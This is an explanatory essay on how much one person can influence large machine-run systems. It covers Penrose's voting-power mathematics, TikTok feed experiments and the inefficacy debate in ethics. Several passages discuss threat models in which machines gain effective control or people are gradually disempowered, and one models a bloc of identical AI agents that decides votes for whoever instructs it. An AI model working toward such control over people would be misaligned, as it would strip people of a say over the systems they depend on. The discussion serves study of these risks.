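# Individual influence over large machine-run systems

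## What it means to influence a machine-run system

A machine-run system is one, such as a platform, a firm or an economy, in which machines make most of the routine decisions. People still build these systems, use them, work in them and, in some cases, can switch them off. The question of individual influence is how much difference any one of these people makes to what the system does, and how that difference changes as the system grows. Voting theorists have long asked this about large electorates. Automation changes the question because a machine-run system may keep working after most of the people in it have stopped contributing.

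The best-known pessimistic answer comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who lived in a cabin in Montana and from 1978 sent parcel bombs to scientists, businessmen and others. According to Smithsonian Magazine, his sixteen attacks killed three people and injured 23. The New York Times and The Washington Post printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), under duress, to try to end the bombings.

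In "Industrial Society and Its Future", Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, and that large organised systems of machines do all the work. Either the machines then make their own decisions without oversight, or people keep control of them. In the first case, he expects people to hand over decisions bit by bit because the machines' decisions give better results, rather than surrender control deliberately or lose it in a machine revolt. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make intelligently. By then the machines are in effective control, because society depends on them too much to survive turning them off. In the second case, the average person may run "certain private machines of his own", such as a car or a computer, but a tiny elite runs the large systems. Kaczynski says that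 this was already so when he wrote, but he expects that better techniques will tighten the elite's hold on everyone else and that the elite will no longer need other people's work.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that doesn't name Kaczynski as the passage's author until the next page. Joy reprinted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in Wired magazine. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of his, and Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he also wrote that he "saw some merit in the reasoning". He argued as an engineer that the parts of a complex system interact and feed back on one another, so a change to one part cascades in ways that are hard to predict, much as the overuse of antibiotics bred resistant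 bacteria.

Joy argued that societies could still give up dangerous technologies, as the United States had given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. His greatest fear was almost the opposite of Kaczynski's. He thought self-replicating technologies would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. Someone can hold both fears only if they accept that the power to wreck a system and the power to steer it may change in different directions.

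The reprinted passage also stops just before Kaczynski qualifies it. In the next paragraphs he considers what happens if artificial intelligence fails and human work remains necessary, allows for mixtures of his scenarios, and admits that there are other possibilities, although he could imagine no plausible one that he liked better. He offers no measurements, but describes two outcomes. Ordinary people lose their say over large systems in both, while the elite keeps its say unless the machines end up in effective control.

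### Participants and operators

A participant is someone who uses, works in or supplies data to a system without running it. An operator is the person or organisation able to start, stop and adjust it. What each can do depends a good deal on the system's type and size.

TikTok, the short-video app, recommends videos to more than a billion monthly users. It picks most of what they see based on signals such as how long they watch. A user can watch a video, skip it, mark it "Not Interested" or leave. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how these signals affect the feed. They ran automated accounts on simulated phones, trained one to favour cooking videos, and copied its viewing history onto new accounts, so that these differed only in what they did next. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it,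 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each cooking video "Not Interested". The last figure was not statistically significantly different from that of an account without any such history.

A participant can change their own feed a lot, at least for a while. Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts stop objecting and go back to watching the topic, and compared them with accounts that kept objecting. After a period of skipping, the old topic came back in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. It came back less often after "Not Interested". One charitable reading is that the feed follows whatever the user did last, but that is less welcome to someone trying to drop a habit. The operator decides how much each signal counts and where to put the "Not Interested" button (TikTok puts it behind the Share menu or a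 long press), and could remove it. The experiment also does not show that one account's signals alter what the other billion users see.

A retailer might work through AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools. The agents order stock, set prices and answer complaints. Customers, suppliers and the remaining employees are participants. A customer can complain or shop elsewhere, and an employee can correct an order that looks wrong. The management is the operator. It can cap what the agents spend, cut off their access to the payment system, replace the model they run on or shut them down. But if the retailer rents that model from an AI developer, it is also a participant in the developer's service, and a change to the model may change how all the retailer's agents behave. The same firm can therefore be an operator in one system and a participant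 in another.

The largest case is an economy in which machines do most of the producing, buying and selling. Joy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined robot industries competing with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as machines replace them there. Participants in a machine-run economy can buy, sell, own shares, vote and, for as long as anyone wants their labour, work. The operator is much harder to identify. Moravec's answer was government, which he thought could tax the robot industries and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. But although a government can tax and regulate an economy, it cannot switch it off and on again as a manager can restart a set of agents, and Kaczynski's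 point about dependence applies most strongly here.

### Marginal influence

All of this talk of what people "can do" needs a measure. Marginal influence is the difference one person's action makes to an outcome, given what everyone else does. Let O(a, r) be the outcome when the person does a and the rest of the world does r. The marginal influence of doing a instead of b is then

O(a, r) − O(b, r),

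with r the same in both terms. The copied TikTok accounts come close to measuring this directly, because they share a history and differ in one behaviour. Marking cooking videos "Not Interested" instead of watching them changed the cooking share of the account's own feed by about 26 percentage points. The outcome has to be named each time. The same tap on the same button may have a large marginal influence on one person's feed and none that anyone could detect on the service as a whole.

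A person's share of the total input is different from their marginal influence, which is how much the result changes when their input does. Kaczynski writes that when a decision affects a million people, each has on average "only a one-millionth share" in making it, and concludes that most people cannot measurably influence the major decisions in their lives. The conclusion may be right, but it does not follow from the size of the share. Suppose a building's control system sets the temperature to the average of what its n occupants request. If one of them asks for a degree more, the temperature rises by 1/n of a degree, so share and marginal influence are equal. Under majority rule they differ. A vote or act is decisive when the outcome would have been different without it. In a two-way vote among 1,000,001 people, each has slightly less than a millionth of the input, but a person's vote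 is decisive if the other million split evenly and changes nothing otherwise. Even an investor with 49% of a company's shares has no marginal influence on a simple-majority vote if a single rival holds the other 51%.

Kaczynski saw part of this. He remarks in a note that people like to cite elections decided by one or two votes, and that such cases are rare. He is right to look at rarity, because nobody knows before the count how the other votes will split. But one still has to work out how rare these cases are and how quickly they become rarer as the electorate grows.

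Feeling in control of a system is a poor guide to whether a person influences it. CNN's *Illusion of control*, which takes its title from a term that the psychologist Ellen Langer pioneered, describes pedestrian-crossing and lift buttons that do nothing when pressed. Vaccaro and colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Control* (2018) that viewers were more satisfied with a feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025) found weaker evidence for this effect. In that study, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues gave a probability sample of 762 American adults a Twitter feed with no control setting, a working one or a fake one. The fake "popularity" slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and a follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

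A control that does nothing therefore seems to add less to people's contentment than the earlier study suggested. Designers can still change how much control people feel they have without changing how much they actually have. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, found that small changes to the design of TikTok's feed can support users' sense of agency. Participants most liked a feed broken into pages, though it had only subtle measured effects. Surveys of how much control people feel they have are useful, but they cannot replace a comparison of outcomes. People can also underestimate their influence, since a voter who feels powerless may break a tie.

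People also have influence collectively. If a candidate wins by 100,000 votes, no single supporter was decisive, but together the supporters produced the result. Evidence that each person has little marginal influence is therefore not evidence that the public has none. Kaczynski's two outcomes differ in how much collective influence remains. Humanity as a whole has lost its influence if the machines are in effective control, but if an elite keeps control, some people still have plenty and the rest have become unnecessary. Kaczynski's own plans relied on the distinction between individual and collective influence. He thought the individual was powerless over major decisions, but also that "active, determined minorities" make history and that a movement could stop technological development.

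### Operating a system and setting its direction

Operational control is the power to start, stop and adjust a particular system. Directional control is the power to change where the whole system is heading over time, including the effects of competition between its parts. The car, which Kaczynski discusses in his manifesto, illustrates the difference. A driver can start the engine, brake, turn and go home, which is fairly complete operational control, but the surrounding traffic still sets the pace. Kaczynski points out that, over a longer period, the spread of cars changed the layout of cities until most people no longer lived within walking distance of work and shops. No driver decided on that, and none could have prevented it by driving differently or even by selling the car.

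Kaczynski thought nobody could control the system's direction short of a revolution, because he believed technical necessity guides it whatever ideology its leaders profess. This is the weakest part of his case, or at least the part he argues least. Cities sometimes build tram lines, tax fuel or close streets to cars, and someone has to decide to do so. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) makes a related objection to Joy, arguing that technological prophecy tends to suffer from tunnel vision and that a future driven by technology looks unavoidable once the social setting is ignored. This objection allows that people can influence the system's direction, but it doesn't show who does or how much influence any one person has.

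The distinction matters most for operators. The company behind a recommendation service can reweight its signals overnight, and the retailer can stop its agents within hours. It is less clear whether either can change the direction of the market around it. Kaczynski observes that a small-business owner often has to adopt a new technology, wanted or not, to remain competitive, and this doesn't seem limited to small businesses. An operator under that kind of pressure would be in the driver's position on a larger scale, able to stop its own system but with little influence over the market.

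Two empirical questions remain. The first is how fast one person's marginal influence falls as the system around them grows. The second is whether operators are exempt from that decline, or whether they keep the power to start and stop their own systems but lose, like everyone else, the power to change the direction of the larger system.

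## Mathematical models of one person's influence in a growing group

A two-way majority vote is the easiest case for calculating how fast one person's marginal influence falls as the group grows. In such a vote, that influence is the chance that the person's vote is decisive. The geneticist Lionel Penrose calculated this chance in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946), with voting in the new United Nations in mind.

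### Penrose's square root law

Penrose assumes that every voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of everyone else. Take one voter and let N be the number of others, which for simplicity is even. The voter is decisive only if the others split exactly in half. The others can vote in 2^N ways, all equally likely, and N!/((N/2)!)² of these are even splits. The chance of being decisive is therefore

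N!/((N/2)!)² × 1/2^N.

In a committee of nine, the other eight members can vote in 256 ways, 70 of which are 4–4 splits, so each member is decisive about 27% of the time.

Factorials are unwieldy for large groups. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2012), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, use Stirling's approximation, which puts m! close to √(2πm) × (m/e)^m. The top of the fraction becomes √(2πN) × (N/e)^N and the bottom becomes πN × (N/2e)^N. Dividing one by the other gives 2^N × √(2/(πN)). The 2^N cancels, which leaves

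chance of being decisive ≈ √(2/(πN)).

This chance of deciding the vote is 8% for N = 100, 0.08% for a million and 0.008% for 100 million. When the electorate grows a hundredfold, one person's share of the vote falls a hundredfold, but their influence falls only tenfold. A person with Kaczynski's "one-millionth share" in a decision would have a 1 in 1,250 chance of deciding it.

The fall is this slow because independent votes mostly cancel out. If a million people vote as if by coin toss, the gap between yes and no is typically around a thousand votes, the square root of a million. An exact tie is then one of about a thousand likely results, rather than one of a million. The chance falls at the same rate when voters can abstain. In *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option*, Kurth (2008) has each voter choose at random between yes, no and abstaining, and finds a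 chance of √(3/(πN)). This is a little higher than Penrose's figure because, on average, a third of the other voters abstain.

Penrose concluded that if a citizen's influence within a country falls with the square root of its population, the country's weight in an international assembly should rise with the square root to compensate. A country of 400 million should then have ten times as many votes as a country of 4 million, despite having a hundred times as many people.

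### How the result depends on its assumptions

Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) point out in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* that measures of voting power, though they look like mathematical definitions, ultimately depend on a statistical model of how people vote. In Penrose's model, each vote is a fair coin toss. Suppose instead that each voter is known to say yes with probability 51%. The chance of an even split among N voters is then Penrose's figure multiplied by (4 × 0.51 × 0.49)^(N/2), or 0.9996^(N/2). For a million voters this factor is about e^−200, and the chance of being decisive drops from 1 in 1,250 to roughly 1 in 10^90.

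Some writers on voting have taken figures of that size at face value. Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician who has done much of the research on real elections, attributes them partly to innumeracy in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). The philosopher Jason Brennan, who had used a formula of this kind, complained in *on the probability of being decisive* (2012) that Gelman and his co-authors had not explained where it goes wrong. The formula is correct for a coin whose bias is known exactly, but nobody knows an electorate's lean that precisely before the votes are counted.

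Uncertainty about p, the probability of a yes vote, changes the result. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then so is every possible count of yes votes among the N others. One of these N + 1 counts is a tie, so the chance of being decisive is 1/(N + 1). More generally, the chance is close to f(½)/N, where f(½) is the forecast's probability density at an even split. If a forecast for a million voters puts the yes side at 51%, with a standard error of two points, f(½) is about 17.6 and the chance is about 1 in 57,000 (arithmetic). This is far below Penrose's figure, but some 85 orders of magnitude higher than if p were known to be exactly 51%.

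An uncertain p also makes votes correlated, because a change in p affects every voter at once. Kirsch models this correlation as "common belief" in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, where a church, an ideology or a dominant media owner tilts all voters the same way on a given proposal. If the typical tilt is as strong in large countries as in small ones, the expected winning margin grows in proportion to N instead of √N. Large votes are then no closer than small ones in percentage terms, and one person's chance of being decisive falls as 1/N. If common belief weakens as countries grow, the margin can grow as any power of N between √N and N.

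Voters may also influence one another directly. Kirsch and Langner (2018), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, use a model from magnetism in which each voter tends to side with the rest, and β is the strength of that tendency. When β is below 1, the expected margin still grows as √N. When β is above 1, the margin grows as N because the electorate tips heavily to one side or the other, and the probability of a tie is less than 1/N.

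Życzkowski and Słomczyński put one citizen's power at 1/N in the limiting case where all N citizens vote the same way. This is better read as an equal share in a joint decision than as a chance of being decisive, since one dissenter among thousands who agree would not change the outcome.

### What elections show

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the fair-coin assumption on election results. If the assumption held, percentage margins would shrink as n^−0.5, where n is the number of voters. In US states' presidential votes from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16. Margins also shrank far more slowly than the square root law requires in contested elections to US state legislatures, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and in European national elections. Across these data, the chance of a decisive vote falls roughly as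 n^−0.9, which is much closer to 1/n than to Penrose's n^−0.5. Making the electorate 100 times larger therefore cuts that chance about 63-fold, compared with tenfold under Penrose's rule.

They attribute this to regional and national swings, such as those caused by a recession or a scandal, which a larger electorate does not average out. California cast 38 times as many votes as Vermont in the 2000 presidential election. If it were made up of 38 independent Vermonts, its result would be about six times easier to predict, but it wasn't appreciably easier. When they removed the swings by centring each year's national result on 50% and reshuffling congressional districts at random into imaginary states, Penrose's law fitted almost perfectly, with an exponent of −0.494. Penrose's mathematics is sound, but his assumption that voters are independent does not hold in real elections.

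Defenders of the law reply that it was never meant as a forecast. Życzkowski and Słomczyński call the approach purely normative, a measure of the power that voting rules give people before anyone knows their opinions. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi agree that rules should ignore passing political patterns, but argue that rules can treat all voters equally without assuming that all combinations of votes are equally likely. Someone writing a constitution could reasonably side with either, but the election data are the better guide to how much influence people really have.

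An appendix to the same paper extends the result to close elections that go to recounts and courts, where no single vote may seem decisive. Within a disputed range around 50%, each extra vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning. Added up over the range, these small gains come to f(½)/n, the same as for one vote that breaks an exact tie.

The philosopher Toby Ord found a lower bound on the chance of casting the decisive vote that needs very little data and assumes only that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak. Suppose the underdog wins with probability q. The underdog's winning results cover half of the possible vote shares, and with the peak on the favourite's side, the density in that half never exceeds f(½), the density at 50%. So q is at most f(½)/2, and the chance of being decisive among n voters is at least 2q/n. For an underdog with a 10% chance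 among a million voters, that works out to 1 in 5 million. When the result is a foregone conclusion, q is close to zero and so is the bound. Gelman's example is California, where 15 to 20 million people vote for president and the probability of a tie in the state is much less than 1 in 20 million.

Candidates in a US presidential election compete state by state for electoral votes. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) therefore multiplied the probability that a state's electoral votes would be needed to win by the probability that the state would be tied if they were. Using forecasts from a week before the 2008 election, they found that an American voter had on average a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidency, and about a 1 in 10 million chance in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. Roughly 130 million people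 voted that year, so the average is about 2/n, whereas Penrose's formula for a single national count would give about 1 in 14,000.

A voter's chance of being decisive varies a good deal with the race and the place. Gelman (2016) suggested the same exercise to Pierre-Antoine Kremp, who ran an open-source forecast of the 2016 election. Kremp estimated a 4% chance that New Hampshire's electoral votes would be critical and, if they were, a 1 in 40,000 chance of a tie there. Multiplied together, these give each New Hampshire voter about a 1 in a million chance of being decisive. As the electorate grows, a person's chance of being decisive falls almost as fast as their share of the electorate.

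### People and a bloc of identical agents

So far every voter has been a person with one vote. A bloc is a set of voters or agents that all act the same way, for instance because they run on the same model. Suppose 10,000 people vote independently, as in Penrose's model, and M identical AI agents join them, each with one vote. The figures in this example are calculated from these assumptions.

Without the agents, one person's chance of being decisive is √(2/(10,000π)), or 0.8%. Once the agents vote, a tie requires the people to lean against the bloc by M votes. The margin among 10,000 independent people follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100 votes. The curve's height at M is lower than its height at zero by the factor

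exp(−M²/(2 × 100²)) = exp(−M²/20,000).

For M = 100 this is 0.61, so the person keeps about three fifths of their influence. For M = 300 it is 0.011, and for M = 1,000 it is about 10^−22, which is effectively zero. The 300 newcomers make up less than 3% of the electorate, but because they vote as one, each person's chance falls by about 99%. If they voted independently, it would fall by about 1.5%.

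The person or organisation that sets the bloc's vote decides the outcome whenever the margin among the human voters is smaller than the number of agents in the bloc. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) gives the probability of this as 2Φ(m/√(n − m)) − 1 for a bloc of m among n voters, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 voters outside the bloc, this probability is 68% for 100 agents and 99.7% for 300.

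These results assume that each person votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, but election data are evidence against that assumption. If the public mood varies, so that the yes share among the people has a standard deviation of five percentage points from one vote to the next, the margin is typically about a thousand votes instead of a hundred. The bloc then has to be ten times larger to have the same relative effect.

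| Agents in the bloc | One person's chance, independent votes | Bloc decides, independent votes | One person's chance, with swings | Bloc decides, with swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80% | – | 0.079% | – |
| 100 | 0.48% | 68% | 0.079% | 8% |
| 300 | 0.009% | 99.7% | 0.076% | 23% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 100% | 0.048% | 68% |

Swings reduce each person's influence by nine tenths before any agent arrives, but they also limit how much a small bloc can reduce it further. With 300 agents present, a person in the swinging electorate is more likely to be decisive than one in the independent electorate. A bloc's effect depends on its size relative to the usual margin, so a bloc reduces individual influence most where votes are usually close. The example also assumes that the agents always agree, an assumption that experiments with mixed groups of people and AI agents can test.

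Gelman considers coalitions whose members first vote among themselves and then all back the winner. In a committee of nine, three members who do this raise their own chance of being decisive from 27% to 39%, while each of the six outsiders drops to 16%. If five members do it, they have 37.5% each and the other four have none. Average influence falls in both cases. In a large electorate of n independent voters, the best size for a single coalition is about 1.4√n. For 10,000 people, that means 140 members, each with a 5.7% chance of deciding the outcome instead of 0.8%. If the whole electorate forms such coalitions, the gain disappears and each person is about a fifth less likely to be decisive than if nobody had formed one. Gelman compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best move leaves all of them worse off.

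A bloc of agents under one instruction has no internal vote, so all the influence it gains goes to whoever gives the instruction. A person who happens to agree with the bloc will often get the result they want, but agreeing gives them no influence. Gelman gives the example of a committee that splits 90% to 10%, where nine in ten members are satisfied but each is essentially powerless.

### When others copy instead of voting

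Some models reach the opposite conclusion. In *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005), Couzin, Krause, Franks and colleagues simulated groups, such as fish schools, in which only a few members know where to go. Each simulated animal turns away from neighbours that come too close, and otherwise moves towards its neighbours and lines up with them. The informed animals also have a preferred direction, which they balance against staying with the group. The rest have no preference and cannot tell which animals are informed.

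The informed few can still steer the group, and a larger group needs a smaller proportion of informed members to travel in the right direction with a given accuracy. But informed members who weight their own direction too heavily risk splitting from the group. If two informed factions want to go in very different directions, the group tends to follow the larger faction, even if it is only slightly larger.

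The contrast with Penrose arises partly because he follows one voter, while Couzin and colleagues follow the proportion of members who push the same way. A coordinated minority also becomes proportionally more effective as Penrose's electorate grows. A bloc of 100 decides the outcome of 68% of votes among 10,000 independent people, and a bloc of 1,000 does the same among a million, so the proportion needed falls from about 1% to 0.1%. This advantage disappears when opinion swings across the whole electorate, because the typical margin then grows in proportion to the electorate.

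The rest of the contrast between voting and movement in a fish school comes from how individual actions combine. In a vote, each ballot adds one to a total, however many others are cast, and new voters bring their own preferences, which may oppose those of existing voters. In a school, fish copy their neighbours' movements. When an informed fish turns, its neighbours adjust, and their neighbours adjust to them, so its choice can reach many fish it never meets. The uninformed majority adds followers without adding opposition.

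The finding concerns proportions, and a smaller proportion of a much larger group may still be more animals, so none of this shows that a lone individual can steer a thousand others as easily as ten. The finding does show that members' influence depends on whether the others will follow, as well as on the group's size. AI agents that adjust to what those around them do would resemble the uninformed fish, and a few determined people might lead them. If the agents instead held to a fixed instruction, they would act like the bloc, and the people around them could change the outcome only by outvoting them.

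## Whether a very small chance of making a difference gives a reason to act

Most people treat a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an election as no chance at all. If an act will almost certainly change nothing, its consequences seem to give no reason to do it. Philosophers call this the inefficacy objection. It is most awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences alone, because many of them want to say that people should vote or stop buying factory-farmed meat. It is also a problem for anyone who gives consequences some weight.

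James Fanciullo explains in *What Is the Point of Helping?* that if no single act makes a difference, its effects cannot give anyone a reason to hold back. If everyone accepts this objection, each person presumably goes ahead, and the bad outcome follows.

Two cases from the philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) have shaped the debate. In Harmless Torturers, a thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. Together they cause severe pain, but no victim could feel the difference if one torturer didn't press the button. Julia Nefsky retells the other case, Drops of Water, in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023). Ten thousand men in the desert are in agony from thirst. Ten thousand other people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will take it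 to the men to share equally. If everyone contributes, each man gets a pint. But one person's pint adds only a ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, to each man's share, and nobody's suffering seems to depend on one drop.

Parfit thought the torturers acted wrongly. He held that an act can be wrong because of effects too small for anyone to perceive, and suggested that people who disagree could appeal to what the group does together. He also warned against ignoring tiny chances when the stakes are very large.

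### The expected-value reply

The consequentialists Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan based a general reply on tiny chances of making a difference. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. An act that usually does nothing can have a high expected value if it occasionally does a great deal of good.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes all three before arguing against them. Norcross supposes that each American chicken eater eats 25 chickens a year and that the industry responds only when demand falls by as much as 10,000 people eat. Someone who gives up chicken then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a cut of 250,000 birds, so the expected saving is

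1/10,000 × 250,000 = 25 chickens a year,

exactly what that person used to eat. Norcross admits that he has no idea what the real threshold is. Kagan's version shows why he thinks it doesn't matter. If every Tth purchase triggers an order for T more chickens, one purchase has a 1 in T chance of adding T chickens. The expected effect is one chicken whatever T is.

The same calculation applies to votes. Suppose an election affects N people, the better result is worth b more to each of them on average, and a voter's chance of being decisive is p. The expected effect of the vote is p × N × b. As N grows, the total at stake, N × b, grows in proportion, so whether the expected effect rises or falls depends on how fast p falls. The table shows results for the voting models already described, with b set at $10 and on the assumption that everyone affected votes.

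| What the voter knows about the others | Expected effect, 1 million people | Expected effect, 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Each votes as if by coin toss, so p falls as 1/√N | about $8,000 | about $80,000 |
| A forecast of 51% for one side, with a standard error of two points, so p falls as 1/N | about $176 | about $176 |
| A forecast of 60%, with the same standard error | less than a tenth of a cent | less than a tenth of a cent |
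| Each votes for one side with a probability of exactly 51% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

If p, the chance that one vote decides the election, falls as 1/N, where N is the number of voters, the expected effect of one vote stays constant as N grows, but if p falls only as 1/√N, the effect grows. The effect would also grow at the rate that Gelman, Katz and Bafumi found in real elections, by about 60% for a hundredfold increase in N. When one side has a solid, well-measured lead, the expected effect is tiny at any N, and if the electorate's lean is known exactly, the effect shrinks towards zero as N grows.

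In the 2008 US presidential election, the average chance that a vote would be decisive was 1 in 60 million. With about 300 million people affected and the same $10 each, an average vote had an expected effect of $50, and a vote in New Mexico, where the chance was 1 in 10 million, had one of $300. Ord concludes, in a passage that appears in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, that voting does net good roughly when the better candidate is worth more to the average citizen than voting costs the voter. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, by the philosopher Zach Barnett, sets a stricter test, requiring that the average benefit be at least twice the voter's cost and that the chance of being decisive not be too low.

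This calculation assumes that the voter cares about other people. Someone who counts only their own $10 has an expected gain of far less than a cent, and that gain does shrink as the electorate grows. The calculation also assumes that the voter knows which candidate is better. A voter who is only 60% sure has a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, which cuts the expected benefit to a fifth. The philosophers Loren Lomasky and Geoffrey Brennan doubt that voters can usually be confident enough. As the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell points out in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), this doubt would apply almost equally to a vote that was certain to be decisive. It is a doubt about the voter's judgement of the candidates, so it isn't evidence that voting has too little effect.

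### Buffers and replacements

Budolfson objects that people often know more than the expected-value reply assumes. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts at the start of each month. Richard has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and the waste doesn't bother him. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Crossing that threshold adds 5,000 shirts, so Kagan's reasoning suggests that each purchase adds about one shirt on average. But nobody who knows Richard's sales would expect this. If monthly sales vary around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500 (a figure added here for illustration), one purchase has an expected effect of less than a ten-millionth of a shirt.

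Budolfson thinks meat is similar. Shops and wholesalers reliably have some meat that goes out of date, and this buffer can absorb the effect of one customer's decision before it reaches a farm. Ranchers also respond weakly to small changes in the price of cattle, because the capital, land and feed available to them largely determine the size of their herds. Budolfson thinks the buffer's reliability matters more than its size, because even a modest buffer that never fails would stop one customer from making a difference, just as one vote would make no difference if polls that are never wrong showed a modest lead.

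Chappell replies that this works only if demand is highly predictable, and social movements can change demand. A person who is considering giving up meat for moral reasons should be especially unsure how many others are about to do the same, and so should not be confident that the next threshold is far away. He accepts that people can reasonably disagree about this. The disagreement is about facts, and sales records and production decisions could in principle settle it. Neither philosopher gives data on how much demand varies or how close it usually is to a threshold.

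Budolfson's electricity example is less convincing. He argues that switching off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on power generation, partly because the change is lost in rounding when the company adds up its meter readings. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell objects to the general idea that a system can respond to large changes but not to the small changes that make them up. For example, if a company rounds total consumption to the nearest 1,000 units, using one unit less usually leaves the rounded figure unchanged but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lowering it by 1,000, so the expected change is still one unit. A threshold reduces the expected effect only when someone has reason to think that the total is far from it.

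Chappell also asks whether buffers create the conflict between individual and collective reasons that makes the objection troubling. Suppose Richard's sales would need 3,000 extra buyers to cross his threshold. If only 500 people would ever buy a shirt on principle, they are powerless as a group as well as individually, and no moral theory is at fault for telling them not to bother. If 5,000 people would, Chappell sees no basis for being so sure that sales won't cross the threshold. The reply is persuasive in the first case but weaker in the second, because 5,000 people might be willing to act if morality required it and yet predictably fail to do so. Anyone who knew that the others would fail to act would still have almost no expected effect.

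A person's choice may make no difference even when their contribution is large, because someone else would do the same work. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023) uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who can take a job developing chemical weapons. If he refuses, another chemist will do equivalent work. Venkatesh finds the same structure in markets. A clothing manufacturer who pays for safer working conditions may lose orders to a harsher rival, so the harm continues. The expected-value reply fails if a replacement is certain, because the chance of making a difference is then zero.

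Replacement is usually partial. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, in which firms buy permits to emit carbon dioxide, one person's saving may free a permit for somebody else, but not all emissions need permits. Venkatesh therefore expects a person who cuts emissions by a tonne to reduce the world's total by less than a tonne, though how much less is again a factual question.

### Harms without a sharp threshold

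Nefsky challenges the assumption that there must be a threshold. In the Drops of Water case, there seems to be no single drop that turns an extremely thirsty man into a merely very thirsty one. If there is none, a donor doesn't have even a small chance of supplying it. Kagan and others answer that if one more drop never helped, then ten thousand drops, added one at a time, could not help either. This is the ancient sorites paradox, in which a heap never seems to stop being a heap when one grain is removed. According to Venkatesh, Nefsky replies that the paradox is a problem for everyone, and that nobody can use it to prove an opponent wrong.

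Chappell thinks Nefsky confuses vague words with vague facts in these examples. There may be no exact point at which "very thirsty" stops applying, but a thirsty man's condition can still improve a little with each drop. On that view, if relief is proportional to water, giving 10,000 men a ten-thousandth of a pint each provides as much total relief as giving one man a pint. A donor therefore has as much reason to pour a pint into the cart that supplies all 10,000 men as to give it to one man.

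Nefsky does not accept that a small physical change has to bring a small change in what matters. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, she suggests that one ordinary act might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without making any difference to the harm the rising sea does. This disagreement is partly about the nature of pain and harm, and partly about whether a difference nobody can feel has any moral weight, so better measurements of water or sea level would not settle it.

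In a variant of Harmless Torturers, there is only one victim. Each torturer increases the victim's pain by a fifth of a barely perceptible amount and gets a pleasant back massage for taking part. Nefsky argues that the expected-value approach would permit this, since each massage seems worth more than the pain its recipient causes. Chappell answers that it depends on how long the pain lasts. Even a tiny increase could outweigh a massage if it continued for decades, while a very brief one might not. The two sides can agree on every physical fact and still disagree about how to weigh a thousand small pleasures against one person's suffering.

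Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to whether it happens. Her example in *Featured Philosop-her* (Nefsky, 2016) is a Hillary Clinton supporter who thinks of her vote as real progress towards electing Clinton. If pressed, the voter may admit that her vote will not change the result and say that she votes out of duty or to express support. Nefsky thinks the voter was right about something important when she first saw her vote as progress.

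She also argues that duty and self-expression cannot replace this idea, because neither explains why a person should give the water itself. Holding up a supportive banner would show solidarity with the thirsty men just as well. Saying that a person should do their part in relieving the men's thirst assumes that the water helps.

Chappell considers it incoherent, or at least unmotivated, to say that contributions together cause harm when no increase in their number makes any difference. Nefsky's view that an act can help without making a difference matches how many people think about joining a common effort, but it leaves unclear how strong the reason to help is. A person can compare an expected effect of $50 with an hour's work at a food bank, but would find it much harder to compare that hour with a contribution that leaves everyone exactly as well off as before.

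However, expected effects do not settle what people are obliged to do. Nefsky compares Ms. Lavish, who drives a large car for fun most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who lives frugally but occasionally drives to the woods to hike. Their trips can produce the same emissions and the same pleasure. Judging each trip by its expected value would then mean permitting both or condemning both, although most people would criticise Lavish and not Green. Nefsky concludes that the obligation must be an imperfect one, which leaves people some freedom over how and when they meet it. Even if Nefsky is right, a small expected harm may still give some reason against each trip, though not always an obligation.

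### Absolute influence and equal influence

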